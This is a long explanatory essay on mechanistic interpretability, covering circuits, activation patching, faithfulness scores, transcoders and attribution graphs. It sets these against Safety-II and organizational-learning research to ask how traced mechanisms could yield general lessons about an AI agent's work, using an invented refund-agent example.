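# From mechanisms traced on single inputs to patterns that hold across an AI system's work

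## Circuits, features and the range of inputs an explanation covers

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Training a language model produces internal procedures that its developers did not choose, so researchers have to recover them afterwards by measuring the model's activity and interfering with it. Researchers can now trace how a model produced one output, or identify the parts that handle a narrow range of similar prompts.

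An organization that gives work to an AI system may want more than this. To learn from the system's work, it needs to know which patterns hold across varied circumstances and under what conditions they hold. Whether existing studies can supply such patterns depends on which inputs each study used and how it used them. Judging that requires a few technical ideas.

### How a transformer arrives at the next word

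Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to these numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

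Two kinds of parts do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: at the last word of a sentence, for instance, a head can pick up information from an earlier name and add it to the stream there. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the content of the stream into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result again. For each layer,

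stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block.

After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Because the outputs add up, the contribution of a head in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 10, and any later component can use it. Circuit researchers, including Li and Subramani (2026) in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore represent the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later one that its output can reach. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in its graph. A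 circuit is a subgraph that accounts for a particular behaviour.

One much-studied behaviour is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and items. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer the attention of a final group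 of heads away from "John", and this group copies the remaining name into the output.

### Neurons, features and the networks that look for them

Components are coarse units, because each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, the individual numbers in its expanded list. The models Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads. This makes both inconvenient units of explanation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activity that respond to a recognizable property of the input or of the planned output. In the IOI sentence, one feature might be active wherever a name occurs for the second time.

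To find features, researchers train auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE represents the activity at one point in the model as a combination of a few active features out of many. It computes the features' strengths as g(W(x − b) + c), where x is the model's activity, W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and g is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. It then approximately reconstructs x from the active features.

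A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP block, whereas an SAE only redescribes a state. The transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output, using a wide layer in which few features are active at once. Training reduces the prediction error and the overall amount of feature activity, and leaves the language model unchanged. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) used transcoders to trace influence through MLP blocks, a gap in earlier circuit work. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. With transcoders in place of MLP blocks, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt.

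Researchers still disagree about the right unit for describing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of plain neurons can be as small and as accurate as circuits of SAE features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that features that closely match a single neuron account for about half of the feature activity in late layers. Other features varied more between training runs. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 closely matched a feature in a second run, and about 7,600 of those also matched a neuron.

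Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how consistently a unit responds to one recognizable thing. Neurons did as well as transcoder features on the inputs that activated each unit most strongly, but worse on inputs drawn from the whole range of its activity. A neuron's label can therefore be right for the inputs a researcher is most likely to look at but wrong for many others.

### Activation patching

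To find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour, researchers replace some of its internal activity on one prompt with activity from another prompt and watch the output. This is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. Applied to the IOI sentence, they go as follows:

1. Clean run. The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the researcher stores the output of each component. The logit of "Mary" is higher than that of "John".
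2. Altered run. The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the sentence ends "Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference (still "Mary" minus "John") is negative.
3. Patched run. The model processes the altered sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with the value from the clean run and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

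If the answer moves back towards "Mary", the component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. For example, if the logit difference were 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the altered run and −1.4 in the patched run, the patch would have restored 2.1 of the 7 points that the alteration removed, or 30%. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component and compares the results.

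Patching can also copy activity from the altered run into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activity into an altered run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether the model needs that component. If either of two components can do the job alone, disrupting one of them changes little. In the IOI circuit, for example, when Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name into the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead.

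The choice of altered sentence limits what the experiment can find. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reveals the parts of the model that track which name is the indirect object. Hanna and colleagues instead replaced it with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable and reveals the parts that depend on a repeated name. Neither experiment detects parts that treat the clean and altered sentences alike, such as any that establish that a name should come next. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching supports claims only about the prompts in the experiment.

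### From scores on single prompts to a task circuit

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately would take 32,491 patched runs for a single prompt. Attribution methods estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) relies on the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with the input of a component, and one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for all components together. For an edge from component u to component v, the score on one prompt is

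score = (z′ − z) · g,

where z is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ its output on the altered prompt, and g the gradient with respect to the input of v. If z, z′ and g were the single numbers 2.0, 0.5 and 0.4, the score would be −0.6: altering that edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.6.

The estimate treats the model's response as linear. Where the logit difference is flat around the clean prompt, the gradient is close to zero, so even an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues developed a variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), that averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and altered prompts. They found five blends sufficient.

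A researcher who keeps only the top edges or components for one prompt has a per-input circuit. Most studies go further and combine prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the usual workflow: score each edge on each of the n prompts in a dataset, and then take the mean,

average score of an edge = (score on prompt 1 + … + score on prompt n) / n.

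The researcher ranks the edges by this average and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%, on test prompts not used in the ranking. The result is a task circuit, a single circuit for the whole dataset. Li and Subramani instead extract a circuit for each prompt, then keep the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits.

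Averaging an edge's scores across prompts hides how they vary. An edge that scores 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same mean as one that scores 0.4 on every prompt, and scores of opposite sign can cancel. The finished task circuit doesn't show these differences, and Rai and colleagues found that a single circuit can combine the mechanisms of two different tasks.

### Faithfulness

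The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour survives when the researcher disables everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything disabled. The function m measures the behaviour; for IOI it is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", averaged over the test prompts. To disable an edge, researchers commonly feed it the activity from the altered prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. The score is above 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and below 0 if the circuit does worse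 than the empty circuit.

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues supplies figures for an example. The full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit alone reaches 3.10. If the empty circuit favours neither name, m(∅) is 0 and

f = (3.10 − 0) / (3.56 − 0) = 0.87.

Wang and colleagues report the same 87% from a simpler comparison without a baseline. Suppose now that the researcher disables edges by substituting activity from the sentence that ends "Mary gave an apple to". The empty circuit should favour "John" about as strongly as the full model favours "Mary", so m(∅) is roughly −3.56. A circuit that still favoured "Mary" by 3.10 would score 6.66 / 7.12, or 0.94. In practice m(C) would shift as well, which makes scores from different studies even harder to compare. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in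 method often alter the score significantly.

A circuit can also score high and still be missing parts. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the logit differences that remained. These were close for most choices of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference.

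### One prompt, one task label, one job

Researchers may claim that an explanation built with these tools covers a single prompt, a set of prompts with the same task label, or the varied situations that come up in a job.

Patching can show that the model needs a certain head to answer "Mary" on a single prompt. Arora and colleagues use a definition of a circuit in which both nodes and edges can differ from input to input, so the finding may not hold for another prompt, even one from the same template.

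A task label covers more inputs. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model made a particular decision and asking how it solves a general class of problems. They note that work on general classes relies on the hypothesis that a model generalizes because it uses shared computation for many inputs. The researcher sets the limits of the class by writing the templates and choosing the alterations, so even a very large set of prompts can be narrow, like the 100,000 IOI sentences generated from 15 templates.

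Each work situation an AI system handles consists of a request, the available tools, the history so far, standing instructions and the state of the environment. For example, an assistant that drafts minutes might have to record who gave which task to whom. This is the same relation as in the IOI sentence, but here the transcripts are long, people interrupt each other, two of them share a first name, and an instruction from last week asks for job titles instead of names. A lesson about this work would be a conditional regularity, which is a pattern stated together with the conditions under which it holds.

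Evidence that an explanation holds on one of these ranges does not show that it holds on the next. Even a small departure from the templates can matter. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect (0.4%), which rules out the added length as the cause. The circuit gave reason to expect this weakness, since it works by detecting a repeated name, but it does not fully explain the failure. The heads that suppress the repeated name also responded to the second "Mary". This pattern did not occur in any of the sentences used in the original analysis, and Wang and colleagues consider it outside the scope of that analysis.

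## Studies of organizational learning: what a lesson has to hold across

Hospitals and airlines already look for patterns in their staff's work that hold under particular conditions. Most of their methods start from accidents and errors. Since the 2000s, some safety researchers have argued that organizations should also study ordinary work in which nothing goes wrong.

### Safety-II: learning from work that goes right

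The best-known version of this argument is Safety-II, which Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) set out for health care in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They call the older view Safety-I. In that view, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators trace an accident to a part, procedure or person that failed, then remove the cause or add a barrier. Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. If one operation in 10,000 fails, investigators following Safety-I study that failure and ignore the 9,999 operations that succeeded.

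Hollnagel and colleagues explain the successes by performance adjustment, meaning that people adapt what they do to the conditions they find, because instructions can't cover every situation and time, staff and information run short. A guideline on headache or asthma can be fifty pages or longer, and a doctor who read and applied all of it for every emergency patient would have almost no time left for treatment. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore distinguish work-as-imagined, what managers and designers think happens, from work-as-done.

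Adjustments made under pressure are approximate. They are usually good enough, but sometimes several combine and cause harm. On this view, success and failure have the same source, and an action that went wrong today has probably gone right many times before. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that organizations should choose events to study by frequency instead of severity, and examine many of them "in breadth" to find patterns. They would keep Safety-I methods for most adverse events, which they consider relatively simple.

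Hollnagel and colleagues support their argument with examples and give no data on whether organizations that learn this way have fewer accidents. Circuit research decomposes a model into parts, but they hold that clinical work cannot be meaningfully decomposed, though they accept that decomposition has had some success with technological systems. An AI agent is a technological system, but its work varies with the situation much as a clinician's does, so their argument doesn't settle whether tracing its parts is enough.

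Ordinary work also supplies the base rates needed to interpret failures, which incident reports alone cannot provide. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) illustrates this with two invented sectors of air traffic control. In sector Blue, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft climb or descend, compared with 50% in sector Red. Most workshop audiences say that Blue has the bigger problem with climbing and descending aircraft. But aircraft in Blue spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending, and aircraft in Red only 10%. Per hour of flight, climbing and descending is no riskier than level flight in Blue, but it produces nine times as many incidents in Red.

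People adapt to a changed context without being asked. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that after an organization automates their task, the work still needs those adaptations, but there may be nobody in a position to make them. Because much of the staff's expertise is tacit, the Foundation recommends specifying the automated version by observing the whole range of the task as well as asking staff what they do.

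### A field study on the flight deck

American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes an attempt to collect such observations. Trained observers made 100 flight-deck observations over the 10 months ending in December 2019. They wrote a narrative of each flight and coded every instance of what the airline calls resilient behaviour. For each instance, they recorded the phase of flight, any outside pressure such as weather, which pilot acted first, and one of 27 specific behaviours in four groups (learn, plan, adapt and coordinate). While cleaning the data, the team removed 110 entries that showed only compliance with standard procedures. The final data set had 2,052 entries.

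Some results showed a gap between work as imagined and work as done. Saying aloud that the workload has changed is central to the airline's own model of how crews handle threats and errors, yet observers recorded it only 11 times. In 58% of entries, they saw no outside pressure that could have prompted the behaviour. A programme that collected data only when something threatened the flight would have missed much of this behaviour.

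On each flight one pilot flies and the other monitors. Observers recorded fewer resilient behaviours when the first officer flew and the captain monitored than when the roles were reversed, and this finding interested the airline's managers most. Part of the difference came from the coding rules, because the captain normally counts as the flying pilot on the ground and over 44% of the entries came from ground phases. When the team left those phases out, the difference shrank. First officers who were flying also seldom asked the captain for input, but that count included the ground phases.

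The team then looked for the same pattern in other data. Ratings from a separate audit programme also varied with seat and role, although there were too few to explain why. The airline reported comparable findings from interviews with eight pilots. It was still investigating how often first officers asked for help, and would then decide whether the result should affect training. The airline's finding was therefore a pattern that held across many flights, was tied to a condition (who was flying), had been checked against a second source and might be useful to instructors.

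All of this depends on observers agreeing about what they saw. When four observers coded the same two flight reports in a calibration exercise, all four chose the same broad group of behaviour in 48% of cases, but the same specific behaviour in only 27%. American Airlines considered this agreement surprisingly high because two of the observers had at most three months' experience. The team later wrote a codebook with examples. Researchers who compare circuits across prompts face a similar problem, because the number of cases that "share a mechanism" depends on how finely they define the mechanism.

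### How much one event can teach

Observing a hundred flights is expensive, and some events are too rare to observe that many times. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organizations learn when they have little past experience. They describe two strategies: experiencing a rare event more richly, and simulating experience by working through events that might have happened.

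The Flight Safety Foundation, drawing on their work, explains how investigators can learn a lot from a single event. They can treat it as a detailed story instead of one data point. Experts from different fields will interpret the story differently, and it contains many smaller events whose connections can be studied. A single event can also reveal a hazard nobody had considered. In medicine, *Why statistical inference from clinical trials is likely to generate false and irreproducible results* makes a similar case for studying one patient thoroughly, because differences between patients can't confuse the result and many such studies could eventually reveal the main types of a disease.

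The same article concedes that inferences from individual case studies are uncertain. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that organizations in nuclear power and aviation investigate accidents in great detail but have few of them to learn from. More detail about one accident doesn't show how many others happened the same way. The outcome of a single case can also mislead, because it doesn't always reflect how good the process was.

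March and colleagues also point out that an organization needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be correct about it, and that the methods they observed guarantee neither. Members may agree on a detailed and convincing account of one accident long before anyone has tested it.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides ask different questions. Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, in *Experiencing the Improbable* (2009), distinguish between viewing rare events as probabilities, usually calculated from frequencies, and viewing them as occasions for making sense of something unusual. One event can show that something is possible and suggest how it came about. It can also refute a universal claim, as when a single refund paid without a check disproves "the agent always checks the order first". Finding out how often the same thing happens, and under what conditions, requires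 looking at other cases.

### Invariance: why a useful lesson can have limits

If an organization does find a pattern across many cases, the pattern will probably have exceptions. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalization with exceptions can still explain things, but that it must be invariant, meaning that it stays true under certain kinds of changes, including interventions. An intervention changes one variable in a way that affects the outcome only through that variable, as a well-controlled experiment does.

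Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the growth of a plant as an example:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + error.

If giving this plant a little more water would raise its height by about a₁ times the extra amount, a gardener can use the equation to decide what to change and predict the result. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore consider the equation minimally explanatory, even though it isn't a law of nature and may be false of other plants.

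An equation that predicts a plant's height from the season's total water will be wrong if the gardener pours all of that water on the last day. Hitchcock and Woodward would replace the total with the amount for each week. The new equation would hold under more ways of watering because it accounts for when the plant is watered.

They consider this kind of improvement perhaps the most fundamental way in which one explanation can be deeper than another, and they illustrate it with falling objects. Near the surface of the Earth, Galileo's law gives

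h = 4.9 t²,

where h is the height of the drop in metres and t the time in seconds. An object dropped from 20 metres takes about 2.0 seconds to land. On Mars the same drop takes about 3.3 seconds, so Galileo's formula fails there. Newton's laws give, for short drops,

h = (GM / 2R²) t²,

where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the mass and radius of the planet. With the Earth's values the bracket comes to 4.9, and with those of Mars to about 1.9. The newer formula turns an unstated background condition, being on Earth, into variables that a user can check. Someone who works only on Earth can keep using Galileo's version, provided they know where it stops working.

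In Hitchcock and Woodward's view, a generalization must hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values to explain anything. They compare one that holds only at scattered values to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. A pattern confirmed on three very different prompts could therefore still be unreliable on ordinary variations of each prompt.

They also distinguish applying to many things from holding under many changes. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, the other in a single species of snail. Generalizations about the widespread circuit apply to far more animals, but they might hold under exactly the same interventions as those about the rare one. Similarly, reuse (the share of each per-input circuit made up of parts that recur across inputs) measures how widespread those parts are, but not whether they would keep doing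 the same thing if the request, the tools or the instructions changed.

Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, simple generalizations drawn directly from data often predict better within their own domain than deeper theories do. An organization may likewise predict its agent's errors better from counts of past errors than from a circuit. The circuit becomes more valuable when conditions change, if the explanation includes those conditions.

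### An invented example: the skipped order lookup

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent is supposed to look up each order before it pays, but it sometimes skips this step. Researchers trace one of these cases. They find that the customer's message quoted an order number and a price, and that features responding to these details pushed the model directly towards the refund, as if it had already seen the order record. This case and all the numbers given for it below are invented.

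The shop wants to know what share of its skipped lookups have this cause. If the true share is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all have it is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The researchers can rule out shares that would make their result very unlikely. With the usual 95% confidence, the lowest share they cannot rule out satisfies

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

For example, when n = 10, 0.05^(0.1) is about 0.74. If the cause accounted for less than 74% of skipped lookups, all ten cases would match it less than 5% of the time.

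| Cases traced, all with the same cause | Lower bound on its share of skipped lookups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

After one trace, then, the researchers can say only that the cause accounts for at least 5% of skipped lookups, and even this assumes that they picked the case at random. If they chose it because a customer complained or the transcript looked strange, the trace shows that the cause exists, but not what share of skipped lookups it causes. An exception also lowers the bound. If 58 of 59 cases match, the equation becomes p⁵⁹ + 59p⁵⁸(1 − p) = 0.05, and the bound drops from 95% to about 92%.

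These figures describe only skipped lookups. As with the two air traffic sectors, the shop also needs to know what happens when the agent works as intended. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 refunds and skipped the lookup in 50, and the same features were strongly active in all 50. If they were just as active in 450 of the 950 refunds where the agent looked up the order, then only 50 of the 500 refunds with this activity, or 10%, ended in a skipped lookup. Some other factor must also affect the outcome, and a study of failures alone would not reveal that.

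Some skipped lookups may not be failures. An earlier tool may already have put the order record into the conversation, making a second lookup unnecessary. The shop's rule describes work as imagined, and in these cases the agent got the same information another way. A pattern that groups these cases with refunds paid on the customer's word alone would be a poor guide to what needs fixing.

The sampling calculation also covers only the population the researchers sampled. Suppose they sampled refunds from March, when every order came through the shop's own website. In April the shop starts to accept returns from other sellers, the lookup tool often times out, and the agent gets a new instruction to keep replies short. Fifty-nine matching cases from March put no bound on the cause's share in April. The researchers would have to sample again, or change these conditions one at a time and check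 whether the features still have the same effect. Conditions changed in a similar way at American Airlines when the pandemic began soon after its observers had finished their 100 observations, and its interviewers added questions about how pilots' approach to work had changed.

A useful lesson for the shop might read: "When a customer quotes an order number and a price, and no order record is in the conversation, the agent often pays the refund without looking up the order. This holds for orders from our own website, and we have not tested it when the tool times out." The shop could then block any refund that lacks a lookup result. The block would work whatever the cause inside the model, so the trace may add little for this one error. The trace would add more if the same features also led the agent to skip warranty or identity checks, where nobody had yet thought to add a block.

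Before an organization treats a traced mechanism as a lesson about its AI system's work, it needs answers to four questions:

1. Does the mechanism recur? A random sample of cases, including successful ones, would show how common it is and how often the behaviour follows.
2. Does it transfer? Researchers would have to test it on inputs that differ from those on which they found it.
3. Under what conditions does it change? An answer would name the requests, tools, histories or instructions that strengthen, weaken or replace it.
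4. Can someone act on it? An intervention based on the mechanism would have to change the agent's behaviour in the intended way, without spoiling the cases that already go right.

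## Tracing one prompt at a time

In the refund example, researchers traced a skipped lookup back to details in the customer's message. The best-known method for this is the attribution graph, in the form the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in October 2024.

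### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's block and every later one. For the block in layer 3, for example,

predicted output = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activities of the features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3, and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are learned matrices that convert them into output for layer 3. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token.

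This design makes the graphs shorter and easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. But if the original model really does pass the signal from layer to layer, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

The researchers then substitute the transcoder's predictions for the outputs of the MLP blocks. In an 18-layer test model, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out easy tokens. To match the original more closely, they make two corrections for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, so that every head reads from the same positions with the same strengths as in the original model. They also add error terms, which supply whatever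 the transcoder failed to predict. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The corrections force this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

With attention (and the model's rescaling of its activity) frozen, features influence each other linearly:

influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t.

If feature s has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to feature t, it adds 1.5 to t's input. If another feature adds −0.4 and an error term adds 0.3, the total is 1.4, and t is active if that total exceeds its threshold. Error terms have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a path back past one.

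Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences, so the researchers score each node by its influence on the output along all paths and keep the highest-scoring ones. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt, moving from the loosest setting to the strictest cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27 and lowered a score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for from 0.87 to 0.58.

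Finally, researchers group the remaining features by hand into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

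### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could first work out the state and then the capital. In the attribution graph, Dallas features activate Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, and this group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

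Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas group fell, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Haiku answered with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from the same sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

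These experiments show that a representation of Texas helps cause the answer on this prompt. The swap also shows that the step from state to capital works when the state comes from another prompt. Features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly to have the same effect. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations report the same intermediate step and shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google.

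But the Dallas graph is one of the successes. The Anthropic team estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample, so these cases can't show how common a mechanism is.

### What the graph leaves out

When attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the output, but omits the step in which a head finds "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph showed that Haiku copied the letter of the right option but not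 how it picked out that option. An agent that has to find one order record in a long conversation probably depends on this kind of step too. Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to attention, and others trace attention signals directly, again one prompt at a time.

Error terms matter most on unusual inputs. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a macro that searches for passwords. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find out what had triggered it. An organization is likely to want explanations for strange inputs like this one, which the transcoder seldom saw in training.

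Pruning can hide features that are active on several prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and identified 27 features in the groups that the three languages share. Twenty of the 27 were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. A researcher who compared only the pruned graphs would miss that the other ten were active in all three languages.

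A graph also traces backwards from a single output token, so it shows why the model produced that token but not why it didn't produce another. By default, it includes only active features. In Haiku, for example, features that promote "can't answer" are inactive when the model recognizes a name, because other features suppress them. The researchers identified these inactive features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Similarly, a graph for the refund message would show what promoted the refund, but not why the agent skipped the order lookup. To learn what usually makes the agent call the lookup tool, researchers would need a similar case in which it did so.

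Even a graph that looks complete is still a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but individual predictions can still be wrong. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

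### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

A transcoder also offers a way to look beyond single prompts. The activity of a feature varies from prompt to prompt, but one part of its connection to a later feature does not. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight:

V = (everything s writes to the stream before t reads it) · (the direction t reads).

These global weights could in principle show how features interact on any input, but interference makes them hard to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some connection, including pairs whose connection never affects the output because they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

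They reduced the interference by taking into account how often features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ),

where aₛ and aₜ are the activities of the two features. Suppose two features have virtual weights of 2.0 and 0.5 to the same target. If the first is never active at the same time as the target, its adjusted weight is 0. If the second has an average product of 0.6 with the target, whose own average activity is 0.2, its adjusted weight is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5.

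For the games feature, this adjustment removed many of the unrelated connections. But the result depends on the text used for the averages, so it may not hold for other kinds of work. Many very small virtual weights also become large only because the features often occur together. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the adjustment hides an important connection. Neither version of the weights includes influence that passes through attention.

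### Addition: from one sum to all two-digit sums

Global weights worked better when Ameisen and colleagues restricted them to a small, well-defined task. Their example was the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph for this prompt has two main paths, which together produce Haiku's answer, 95. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" activating a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, with features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating features for sums that end in 5.

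A researcher can't tell from this one sum whether a feature responds to 36, to numbers ending in 6 or to numbers in the thirties. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measured each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as regularly spaced points. Within two-digit addition, the plot describes the feature completely. The researchers also used the plots to correct some of their labels. From text samples alone, they had thought that one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it detected "6 plus 9".

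The plots also help explain why the model needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four inputs. A feature that is active only when the sum is 5 therefore can't read the two numbers directly.

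Interventions on 36 + 59 mostly confirmed the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate hardly changed, and Haiku answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The 98 is consistent with adding 9 to 9, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

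They then examined the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections made sense, with features for single numbers feeding features for pairs of digits, which fed features for sums. This extended the trace of one sum to a map of two-digit addition. They could do this because they could list every input in advance, which isn't possible for refund requests.

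The idea of plotting activity over all pairs came from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They asked whether language models follow a general procedure for arithmetic or memorize answers, and studied neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts that the model answered correctly to find a circuit. The circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the model were enough to produce correct answers.

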